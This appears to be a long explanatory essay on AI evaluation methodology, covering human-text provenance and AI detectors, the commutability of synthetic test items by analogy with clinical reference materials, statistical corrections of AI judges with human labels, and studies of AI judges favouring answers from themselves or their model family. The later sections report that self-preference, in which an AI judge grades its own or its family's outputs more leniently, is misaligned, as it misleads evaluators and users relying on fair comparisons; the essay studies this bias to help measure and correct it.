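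Wrongly flagging human text as AI barely changes the AI share of the text that passes, but it can make the remaining human text unrepresentative. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Theologians may use AI more, or their formal prose may look more like AI output. If the second explanation is right, filtering would remove about a quarter of the human-written theology abstracts and almost none of the chemistry ones.

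Nobody can tell which explanation is right without texts of known origin. Desai and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested models on 1,000 new news articles, so they counted an article as human if Pangram did. Their test therefore measured agreement between detectors rather than accuracy. Old archives are better. *IdeaLens* tried four detectors on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, and three flagged none. Karr and colleagues found no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

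### Watching people write

Old pages can't show how a detector treats people writing today, who may have picked up phrases from chatbots. To find out, a test maker can bring identified people into a room, give them computers without internet access, keep every draft and run the detector on what they write.

Supervised collection also produces new material that no model has seen, but it is slow. Writing 500 questions at 45 minutes each takes 375 hours, plus the supervisors' time. Supervisors can vouch only for what happens in the room, so a contributor may still use ideas they got from a chatbot the night before.

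### The comparison with low-background steel

People who want to preserve old text often compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air carried radioactive particles, some of which ended up in the metal. Instruments that measure very faint radiation need shielding that gives off almost none, so builders of particle detectors and of chambers that measure radioactivity in a person's body used older steel, often from sunken warships.

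*Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) credits the programmer John Graham-Cumming with the comparison to data and says the artist Kyle McDonald made a similar one. Graham-Cumming's website, Low-background Steel, lists archives from before ChatGPT. They include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books and the Arctic Code Vault, a store of open-source software that GitHub placed in a disused mine on Svalbard in 2020. Swan, in *Epochs of contamination*, applies the comparison to the Internet Archive, which has saved more than a trillion web pages.

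The site also lists wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use each word in many languages. Its data ends in 2021, and its creator, Robyn Speer, gave the reasons in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. The web, one of its main sources, had filled with AI text "written by no one to communicate nothing". Speer's example is "delve", a word ChatGPT used so much that its overall frequency rose about tenfold. X and Reddit had also closed off or begun charging for data that used to be free, and Speer no longer wanted to do work that might help generative AI.

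Wordfreq is still a good reference for the language of 2021, but it doesn't show how often people use "delve" today. Other old archives have the same limit, and can't be used in tests of current medical guidelines or recent software. The public ones are also probably in the training data of every leading model, so they work best where leakage does little harm, such as checking a detector's false alarms or studying how language has changed.

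Private archives can avoid the leakage problem. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews predate ChatGPT, the organisers know who wrote each one, and neither the text nor the names had been public. One of the researchers had co-chaired the conference's programme and ran all the experiments on the reviews, so the others never saw them. Old exam scripts, company letters and hospital notes could be used similarly if the people concerned agree.

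Old archives can also contain AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues found AI summaries that someone had later added to web snippets from before 2022. They also excluded non-English texts from their false-alarm check because some might be machine translations.

The steel problem became easier with time. Most countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the open air after a treaty in 1963, and the radioactive particles decayed. Fallout added about 0.11 millisieverts to a person's yearly radiation dose at its peak, but only 0.005 by 2008. New steel is now clean enough for most instruments. AI text does not decay, and no treaty limits how much of it people publish, so the web will probably not become cleaner in the same way.

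Swan doubts that old steel was ever very scarce, since laboratories needed little of it and one battleship could supply many instruments. Evaluators likewise need little test data and can do a lot with a thousand well-documented items, while a developer may want trillions of words of human text for training. Supervised collection can provide a thousand items every year, so a shortage of human text is a bigger worry for developers than for evaluators.

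### Public reserves of human-made data

Burden and colleagues, a group of lawyers and AI researchers, propose a "data trustee" that would store the surviving data from before 2022 and keep adding material it can verify as human-made. They think data from 2024 may still be clean enough for training. Companies with large private collections would have to give others access for a reasonable fee, and a global fund could pass part of the income to the main contributors. Non-commercial researchers might pay nothing. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* encourages publishers to preserve their archives and earn money from them, for instance by licensing them.

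Burden and colleagues mainly want to help new companies compete with those that collected their data early, and to prevent model collapse. A reserve for testing would need different rules. The trustee would have to set some material aside before opening the rest, to prevent leakage, and apply a stricter standard to recent data, since a few AI-written texts can spoil a test of a few hundred items.

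Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a central store has its own dangers. An attacker could expose private letters and messages or insert AI text. Publishing hashes of the whole collection would reveal later tampering, but not AI text already present when the hashes were made. Several smaller reserves would limit the damage from a leak. The trustee would also have to stay solvent and politically independent for decades.

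### When people write with AI

All these proposals depend on someone being able to tell human text from AI text. That is getting harder because many people now write with a model's help. NIST's pilot avoided the problem by excluding text that people and AI wrote together. Desai and colleagues treat the source of the ideas separately from the source of the wording, so a text can count as a person's argument in a model's words, or the reverse.

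Even so, the boundary depends on a convention. One of their datasets includes human documents in which a model changed a median of 2% of the words. They count the wording of these documents as AI, while Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Detectors also disagree about light editing. When Karr and colleagues asked a model to polish human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that in the benchmark *ARB* (2026), two other detectors caught 91% to 94% of text straight from a model but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

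AI-generated ideas can be even harder to spot when people put them into their own words. Desai and colleagues studied 50 stories that people wrote this way from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon recognised them in only 30%.

Whether such help matters depends on what the reference is for. A model that corrects the grammar of a chemistry question probably leaves its answer unchanged. The same correction would spoil the text as evidence of how chemists write. A label of "human" or "AI" cannot serve both purposes, so a provenance record should say who or what did each part of the work, and how anyone knows. For one invented chemistry question, it might look like this:

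| Entry | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Contributor 17, a chemistry teacher, thought of the question | Her signed statement and handwritten notes |
| Wording | She wrote it on 5 October 2026; the next day GPT-6.1 Sol corrected the grammar and changed 6 of its 84 words | Both drafts, saved by the editing software |
| Answer | She worked it out before showing the question to any model | Her signed statement; a hash of the answer, published on 5 October |
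| Detector result | Pangram 4.1 classed the final text as human | The detector's report, which is weak evidence |
| Not known | Whether she had discussed the topic with a chatbot earlier | None |

The hash shows that she had settled on the answer by 5 October, but we have only her word that she worked it out alone. She also has to add some random characters before hashing a short answer such as "4". Otherwise, anyone could hash every likely answer and see which one matches.

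An evaluator testing GPT-6.1 Sol might set this question aside, or compare the model's results on the two drafts. Someone compiling a sample of human prose would take the first draft. Both decisions depend on the details in the wording entry.

The record keeps the teacher's name from the public, but a model may still be able to identify her from her writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the ICML reviews when given only their text. It does best with people who have published a lot, and it would probably fail with a teacher who has written little online. Well-known experts who contribute to a public test should assume that a model can identify them.

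## Whether synthetic test items behave like real ones

A synthetic question can be a poor substitute for what people really ask, even if the evaluator knows which model wrote it and experts have confirmed the answer. Suppose a model writes 2,000 customer emails to test customer-service chatbots. If some chatbots cope better with the model's tidy phrasing than with real customers' muddled writing, the scores will mislead a company choosing between them. Medical laboratories have a similar problem with reference samples, and a standard way to check for it.

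### Correct values that mislead

Laboratories measure fresh blood from patients, but a reference sample has to last for years. The Joint Research Centre made three reference materials for metals in blood by adding calcium, breaking open the cells, filtering the liquid, adding metals and freeze-drying the result. Such a material can affect an instrument differently from fresh blood even if its certified value is correct. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, call a material *commutable* for two measurement procedures if it behaves like real samples when both procedures measure it. If the procedures agree on patients' blood, they should also agree on the reference material. A material can be commutable for one pair of procedures but not for another.

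A virus test shows what can go wrong. Cytomegalovirus is dangerous to people with transplanted organs, so doctors track how much of it is in their blood. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies a standard of freeze-dried virus, grown in cell cultures, so that laboratories with different tests can report results on one scale. Jones, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, checked this standard with a test made by Abbott, their employer. The test has separate procedures for plasma, the liquid part of blood, and for whole blood.

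Samples from 20 patients gave about the same results whether they were diluted in plasma or whole blood. But the WHO standard read about 0.4 lower in whole blood on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which means the test found only about 40% as much virus. A laboratory that used the standard in whole blood to calibrate its whole-blood procedure would correct for this shortfall and report about 2.5 times too much virus in every patient. Nobody knows why the standard behaves this way. It behaved normally in plasma, so Abbott calibrated both procedures with the standard diluted in plasma. A NIST material made of purified viral DNA behaved like the patients' samples in both liquids.

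To reach this verdict, Jones and colleagues plotted each patient's result from one procedure against the result from the other and drew a line through the points. They calculated a band around the line that should contain 95% of further patients' samples. A reference passes if it falls inside the band, and the WHO standard in whole blood fell outside it. Linsinger and colleagues point out that if patients' results scatter widely, the band is so wide that almost any material passes.

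A newer method sets a limit in advance. The laboratory takes the gap between the two procedures on the reference and subtracts the gap on real samples. The material passes if the difference, with its whole margin of uncertainty, lies within the limit, and fails if that whole range lies outside; otherwise the result is inconclusive. One recommendation is to set the limit at three-eighths of the standard uncertainty that users can tolerate. When Linsinger and colleagues applied this method to the three blood materials, 16 of 22 comparisons were inconclusive, 5 passed and 1 failed.

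Calibrating with a commutable material can bring the results of different tests closer together. Soluble transferrin receptor is a protein whose level in the blood rises when the body lacks iron. In *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, Lyle, Budd and colleagues (2023) compared six commercial tests for it on samples from 20 people. The gap between the tests that typically read highest and lowest was 208% of the target value. The WHO's material for this protein was commutable for all six tests, and after the manufacturers calibrated with it, the gap shrank to 55.7%.

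Pools of real human serum did better still, reducing the gap to 13.8% or 4.6%, depending on how suppliers had prepared them. Lyle and colleagues suspect this is because the serum contains the natural human protein, while the WHO's version comes from insect cells. But the comparison was uneven, because the manufacturers recalibrated their tests with the WHO material, while the researchers only calculated the effect the serum pools would have had.

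### The same check for AI systems

In an AI evaluation, the two systems correspond to the two procedures, items from real use to patients' samples, and synthetic items to the reference. The synthetic items are commutable for two systems if the gap between the systems' scores is the same on synthetic items as on real ones.

Suppose a company choosing between chatbots A and B tests them on 20 groups of 100 real customer emails. B scores 4 points lower than A on average, give or take 2. On 2,000 emails written by a model from B's family, B scores 6 points higher than A, give or take 2.

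For the older method, the company needs to know how much the gap varies from one group of real emails to the next. A margin of 2 points on the average of 20 groups implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points between groups. The band for one more group is 2 × √21 ≈ 9.2 points either side of the average, from B trailing by 13.2 to B leading by 5.2. B leads by 6 on the synthetic emails, just outside the band. If the standard deviation had been 6 points, the band would have extended to B leading by 8.9, and the synthetic emails would have passed.

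The newer method gives a clearer result. The gap has shifted by 6 − (−4) = 10 points, with a margin of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8. If the company can tolerate a standard uncertainty of 4 points, the limit is three-eighths of that, or 1.5 points. The range from 7.2 to 12.8 points is entirely above this limit, so the synthetic emails fail even if every answer in the key is correct.

With a margin of 2.8 points, even perfect synthetic emails would have given an inconclusive result rather than a pass. Getting the margin below 1.5 would take about four times as many emails of both kinds, and a company with 8,000 real emails hardly needs synthetic ones to choose between A and B. The larger test is worthwhile only if its result also holds for later systems, which commutability does not guarantee.

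The check also doesn't explain the shift. B may do better on phrasing from its own model family, or the synthetic emails may include more of the topics B is good at. To find out, the company could have people rewrite the synthetic emails in their own words and see whether B's lead shrinks.

Real items can also distort the comparison if they have leaked, a problem that laboratories do not have. *Silencer* found that some models did relatively worse on model-written tests in general than on human-written ones, and attributed this to leakage of the human-written tests. The comparison therefore needs real items that developers have not seen.

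### Simulated users

Some tests go beyond synthetic questions and have an AI model play the customer throughout a conversation, and the choice of model can change the result considerably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent and varied the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the customer. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated user.

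An agent can get similar scores with simulated users that are not equally realistic. On one set of telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated users, but the users' own behaviour scored 0.474 and 0.737. The most common fault, revealing information too early, lowered the agent's success rate by 4 points, while straying from the customer's goal lowered it by 52.

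*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) comes close to the clinical method. It scores groups of real users on how closely they resemble other real users, and sets the cut-off at the score that 97.5% of the real groups reach. A simulator below the cut-off resembles real users less than almost all real groups do. This is a useful check on behaviour, but a company would still have to find out whether the gap between two agents is the same with simulated users as with real ones.

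### What experiments have found

Most experiments with synthetic questions compare the order of several systems and not the gap between two. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats the right order as the minimum requirement for a synthetic test. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's ranks on the two tests. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Kendall's τ has the same range, but counts the pairs of systems that are in the same order on both tests, subtracts those in the opposite order and divides by the total number of pairs.

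*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering. For each of four datasets, it compared about 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), models wrote questions about 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. *YourBench* (2025) used Wikipedia articles to imitate seven subjects of the multiple-choice test MMLU. *Silencer* compared tests written by seven models with established human tests, using the Pearson correlation between scores.

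| Study | Comparison | Agreement with human questions |
|---|---|---|
| Van Elburg and colleagues | Four search settings, same model | τ averaged 0.67 to 0.84 on three measures that compare answers with the key |
| Van Elburg and colleagues | Five models, same search setting | Inconsistent; τ sometimes negative |
| Majurski and Matuszek | 13 models, multiple-choice questions from five writers | ρ = 0.91 |
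| Majurski and Matuszek | 13 models, open-ended questions from five writers | ρ = 0.61 |
| *YourBench* | Average scores | ρ = 1.00 |
| *YourBench* | 56 combinations of model and subject | ρ = 0.30 |
| *Silencer* | Up to 16 models | Correlation of 0.66, or 0.83 after corrections for bias |

Synthetic questions worked well for adjusting one system. In the first experiment by van Elburg and colleagues, the four versions used the same language model and differed only in how many passages they retrieved and how strictly they filtered them. Any advantage the model got from GPT-4o's phrasing applied to all four versions, so it could not change their order much. But four versions form only six pairs, and a τ of 0.67 means one pair is in the wrong order.

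The synthetic questions were much less reliable for choosing a language model. They were generally more specific than human questions, and the systems scored higher on them. GPT-4o's style may also have favoured GPT-4o, one of the five models. The human data was also imperfect, because on two of the datasets real users wrote the questions but a chatbot wrote the reference answers, which an expert then checked and edited.

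Majurski and Matuszek did better partly because the model writing each question was given the relevant passage, while the models taking the test were not. It could therefore write questions that it might not have been able to answer without the passage. When Majurski and Matuszek used textbooks to imitate six subjects of MMLU-Pro, they checked 120 of the questions by hand and found that 111 were sound and had correct answers. The rank correlation with the original test was 0.83.

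Some models wrote much worse questions than others. GPT-4.1-mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, so the scores barely distinguished between them. Llama 4 Maverick's multiple-choice questions agreed best with the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But Maverick had rewritten most of the human questions to make them clear without the passage, and had invented wrong options for them. That could have given it an advantage, although Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewriting made little difference.

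The perfect result in *YourBench* needs some caution because it rests on seven data points, although the study tested eight models. The low correlation across the 56 combinations is not necessarily a failure, because it also reflects differences in how hard each subject is. A synthetic history test could be much harder than the original and still rank the models correctly.

A synthetic test can misidentify the best model, the mistake that matters most to a buyer, and still have a very high rank correlation with the real test. If it puts 13 models in the right order except for swapping the best two, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is still 0.995. High correlations are also easier to get when the systems differ greatly in ability. Majurski and Matuszek studied models ranging from small 3-billion-parameter models to GPT-4.1, and they say their method is not yet suitable for the most capable models.

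### When the order holds and when it does not

One argument for using imperfect tests, which people associate with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, is that rankings can be stable even when absolute scores are not. (Hardt has studied where tests went wrong and why they have still driven progress, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).) The argument is easiest to see by splitting a system's score into three parts:

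score = ability + ease of the test + the system's special advantage on that test

The ease of the test affects every system's score equally, so it doesn't change the difference between two scores. If the systems' special advantages are also equal, the test ranks them correctly. The order of A and B reverses only if B's special advantage exceeds A's by more than A's lead in ability. In the email example, A's real lead is 4 points and B's extra advantage is 10, so the test wrongly ranks B above A.

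The argument holds up well when the errors affect all systems alike. It fits the audits of answer keys, most of which changed scores much more than rankings. It also fits the experiment with four search settings, in which the synthetic questions were too easy but still gave a similar ranking.

Items from a competitor's model are a harder case because they can give one system an advantage. Xu and colleagues estimated this advantage in translation experiments where three models each ranked themselves first. Writing the test texts raised a model's rank by 0.09 to 0.24 of a place in a ranking of three when a separate program did the grading, and by 0.26 to 0.55 of a place when the model also did the grading. They had no human rankings of these translations, so they measured each advantage against the rankings from the other two models' tests.

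The advantage was close to zero when the three models wrote and graded open-ended tasks in English or Korean, in which they write fluently and with variety. But more than a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara were heavily repetitive, and Gemini translated the repetition better than its rivals did. When the three models tested three weaker open models on Bemba, their tests all gave the same ranking. The test writers were not being ranked themselves, and the gaps between the open models were large.

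*Silencer* divides a model's score by the average score of a group of models, and finds that this ratio is 0.103 higher when models take their own mathematics tests and 0.058 higher when they take their own language tests. If the group averages 60%, the advantage is about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language. Phrasing and choice of topics, measured separately, would add about 2.7 points in mathematics and less than 1 in language.

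A correct answer key would therefore remove most of the advantage, but the rest could still reverse the order of two leading systems that are a point or two apart. These figures are averages over older models, so a particular pair of current systems could differ by more or less. The 10-point shift in the email example is much larger than the average effect in *Silencer*, and a company that finds a shift that large should check the answer key first.

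Evaluators can reduce a model's advantage on items it wrote by having several model families write the test. *Silencer* had models rephrase one another's questions and correct one another's answers, then combined their tests. The average remaining advantage was 0.031 with three models' tests and 0.008 with seven.

Using test items from a mix of writers is fair only to systems whose families wrote some of them. Suppose A's family writes half of the emails and B's family writes the other half, and each system gains 10 points on its own family's emails. A then leads B by 14 points on one half and trails by 6 on the other, so it leads by 4 overall, which matches its lead on real emails. But a third system, C, which is exactly as good as A and whose family wrote nothing, finishes 5 points behind A. A small company with a new model could be in C's position.

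### New batches of items

A test maker who replaces old questions with a new synthetic batch cannot assume the new ones behave the same way. Producers of clinical materials have the same problem because donors and manufacturing equipment change. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) allows a shorter check if the original batch passed a full study and the production process has stayed much the same. The producer measures the old and new batches alongside at least three real samples. If many of the tests now in use were not part of the original study, the producer must do another full study.

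They also warn against comparing each batch only with the one before it. If every new batch of synthetic emails favours B by one point more than the last, each comparison may look acceptable, but the tenth replacement will favour B by 10 points more than the original did. The test maker should compare every new batch with one that passed a full study.

This is harder for AI than for blood tests. Three real emails would be far too few, because each gives only a right or wrong result. The model that writes the items may change between batches, and new AI systems appear much more often than new blood tests. The original batch may also have leaked, which would make current systems' scores on it too high. Frozen models from before the leak can still be tested fairly on both batches, but checking how the new batch works for a system released last week requires fresh real items.

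## Correcting AI judges with human-checked samples

A company that has collected realistic customer emails still has to grade the chatbot's replies to them. People can grade a few hundred, while an AI judge can grade thousands. The judge will make mistakes, but the company can have people grade a sample of the replies, work out how the judge errs, and correct its results accordingly. This saves less human work than one might expect, and the correction can make a comparison between two chatbots worse.

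### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 replies and passes 50% of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of good replies that it passes, is 0.90. Its *specificity*, the share of bad replies that it fails, is 0.75, so it passes a quarter of the bad ones. If the true pass rate is θ, then

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives the misclassification correction:

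θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected pass rate is (0.50 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.25/0.65, or 38.5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Without the correction, this judge's pass rates would be too high for any chatbot with a true pass rate below 71% and too low for any better one. A true gap of 10 points between two chatbots would also appear as only 6.5.

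*Prediction-powered inference* uses the differences between human and AI grades instead. People and the judge both grade another 400 replies, chosen at random. People pass 154. The judge passes 200, of which people passed 139 and failed 61. The human pass rate is therefore 11.5 points lower than the judge's. The company subtracts this difference from the judge's 50% pass rate on the 10,000 replies and again gets 38.5%.

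The variance of this estimate has one part from the judge's grades and one from the differences:

variance = var(judge) / 10,000 + var(human − judge) / 400

With variances of 0.25 and 0.179, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The 400 human grades alone would give √(0.385 × 0.615 / 400), or 2.4 points. A refined version adds only part of the judge's information, using the estimate

human rate on the 400 + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 400)

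Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The best value here is about 0.59.

| Method | Standard error, in points | Human labels that would be as precise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels, no judge | 2.4 | 400 |
| Misclassification correction | 3.1 | 250 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 | 500 |
| The same with the best λ | 1.9 | 650 |

The misclassification correction does worse than using the human grades alone because it uses the 400 grades only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with more precise methods, including the refined one above. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the misclassification correction can beat human labels alone, even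 with unlimited replies to grade. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

The judge in the example saves little because its grades predict people's grades poorly. It disagrees with people on 76 of the 400 replies, so the differences between its grades and theirs vary almost as much as the human grades do. Having it grade a million replies would barely help, because the uncertainty from the 400 differences would remain.

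With the best λ and unlimited AI grades, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI grades. In the example ρ² is 0.40, so the 400 labels can never be worth more than about 667. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would have a ρ² of 0.80 on the same replies, and each label would be worth about five.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this advantage largely disappears for the best systems. If the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the system answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method that uses random samples and pass-or-fail grades can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

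For example, suppose the 95% accurate judge grades 1,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time. It catches about 48 of the 50 wrong answers, but also rejects about 48 of the 950 right ones. The judge is as accurate as before, but half of its rejections are now mistakes because wrong answers are so rare. Each human label combined with the judge's grades is therefore only as informative as 1.8 human labels alone.

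In experiments with the multiple-choice test MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the gain from a judge's pass-or-fail grades stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts helped a little. The models tested are old, but the limit is mathematical, so it also applies to new ones. The limit is looser where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, one human-checked label can be worth up to four labels used without a judge.

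Reports on AI judges often give only the rate of agreement with people, which can be high even for a useless judge. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a program that passes 95% of its replies at random would agree with people on 90.5% of them. The program's average grade would also be correct. But its grades would give no information about which replies were right, so they could not reduce the number of human labels needed.

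### Reusing a correction on another system

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to reuse them. Suppose the company improves its chatbot and the true pass rate rises to 50%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, it now passes 57.5% of replies. The misclassification correction gives (0.575 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65 = 50%, the true rate. Prediction-powered inference with the old 11.5-point difference gives 57.5 − 11.5 = 46%, which is too low. Lee and colleagues prefer the misclassification correction for this reason.

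But sensitivity and specificity can change too. For example, the company may have calibrated the judge on English replies and now use it on Finnish ones, where its specificity is only 0.65. If the true pass rate is 38.5%, the judge passes 56.2%, and the old correction turns this into 47.9%. The lower specificity adds 6.2 points to the judge's pass rate, and the correction increases this error to about 9.5 points because it divides by 0.65 (the English sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1). When a judge is close to guessing, this divisor is close to zero and the error can be very large.

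*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with real models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplied the true grades. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
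| Judge's raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Misclassification correction, shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Misclassification correction, separate for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, far from the true value. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimate was −21.8. The separate correction was close on average, but its interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead.

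In biology, the judge's error rates differed enough between the two models to show that a shared correction could mislead. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler asks evaluators to publish this figure, with its uncertainty, for every system. In mathematics, however, the figures for the two models did not differ clearly, and the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. An evaluator comparing close rivals should therefore collect human labels on each system's answers, which means 4,000 labels for ten systems at 400 each.

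Calibration samples also contain few of the mistakes that the correction depends on. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it then labelled 5% of a larger group as similar, the corrected share would be about 2.2%. With one mistake on the dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected share would be about 4.6%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, but they depend on the error rates being the same across all 65,704 pairs that GPT-5.4 went on to classify.

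### Checkers who follow the judge

Both corrections assume that the human grades are right and independent of the judge. People tend to accept a model's suggestion when they see one, as Schroeder and colleagues found with labels for quotations. If the people who check the 400 replies see the judge's verdicts and overlook half of its mistakes, the measured difference falls from 11.5 points to about 5.8, and the corrected pass rate is 44.3% instead of 38.5%. The standard error also falls, from 2.2 points to 1.6, because the human and AI grades now agree more, so the less accurate estimate looks more precise.

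Checkers who secretly ask a chatbot cause the same problem if that chatbot shares the judge's mistakes, as leading models often do. Sometimes evaluators openly use a model to label part of the sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another. The model's labels can help find bugs in a judge, but only the 15 human-scored cases count toward the sample size for a correction.

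Human checkers should grade each reply before seeing any verdict on it. A second group can regrade some of the replies to show how often people make mistakes.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge's error rates can differ between systems because it favours answers from its own model family. To measure this bias, researchers have to account for the quality of the answers, since a judge that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better.

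Unit tests are one way to check AI judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass about 20 times as often if it had written the program itself as it did if an unrelated model had. This may be less because GPT-5 prefers its own style than because the same misunderstanding affects both its code and its grading. Most other judges had much smaller ratios, and on a test of following simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was too uncertain to show any bias. On HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria call for more judgment, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, but the reference there was a majority vote of five AI judges, so the true size could be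 different.

Another way is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, and it ranked them at about 1.04.

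Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Dropping the grading criteria made no clear difference. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, but that figure includes their own answers, so it can't show how they treat answers from other models in that family. The study has not finished its review by doctors, so nobody knows whether the favourable or the harsher rankings are closer to medical opinion.

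*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor answers from other models in their own family. It used four older families of open models, and no judge graded its own answers. In head-to-head comparisons, answers received a share of the verdicts 3.4 to 8.4 points higher from a judge in their own family than from judges in the other families. A simpler method, which compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, had made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, but it mostly measured the higher quality of Qwen's answers. Human verdicts on some of the pairs did not explain away the remaining effect. Familiarity may explain part of it, because same-family text was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%.

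Favouritism varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no self-preference in some Claude models, a bias against its own outputs in Llama 3 8B, and no favouritism towards models from the same family in Llama and Mistral judges. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, panels of judges from several families reduced the bias but did not remove it. A separate human-checked sample for each system costs more, but it corrects for favouritism of any size, even if the evaluator doesn't know its cause.

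### Known-good and known-bad answers

Between full calibrations, evaluators can test a judge on answers they already know to be right or wrong. This is particularly useful when the judge's developer may change it without notice. If a judge normally fails 75 of 100 wrong answers and suddenly fails only 60, the evaluator should stop and recalibrate it. The right answers matter as much, because a judge that fails everything would get a perfect score on the wrong ones.

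Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tried this with a laboratory calculation in organic chemistry, having the free version of ChatGPT assess one correct version and five with planted errors. ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. In one of these two cases, it recognised a mistake in the units but still got the corrected calculation wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the correct version. Because there was only one conversation per case and one person scored them, the trial demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about ChatGPT's error rate.

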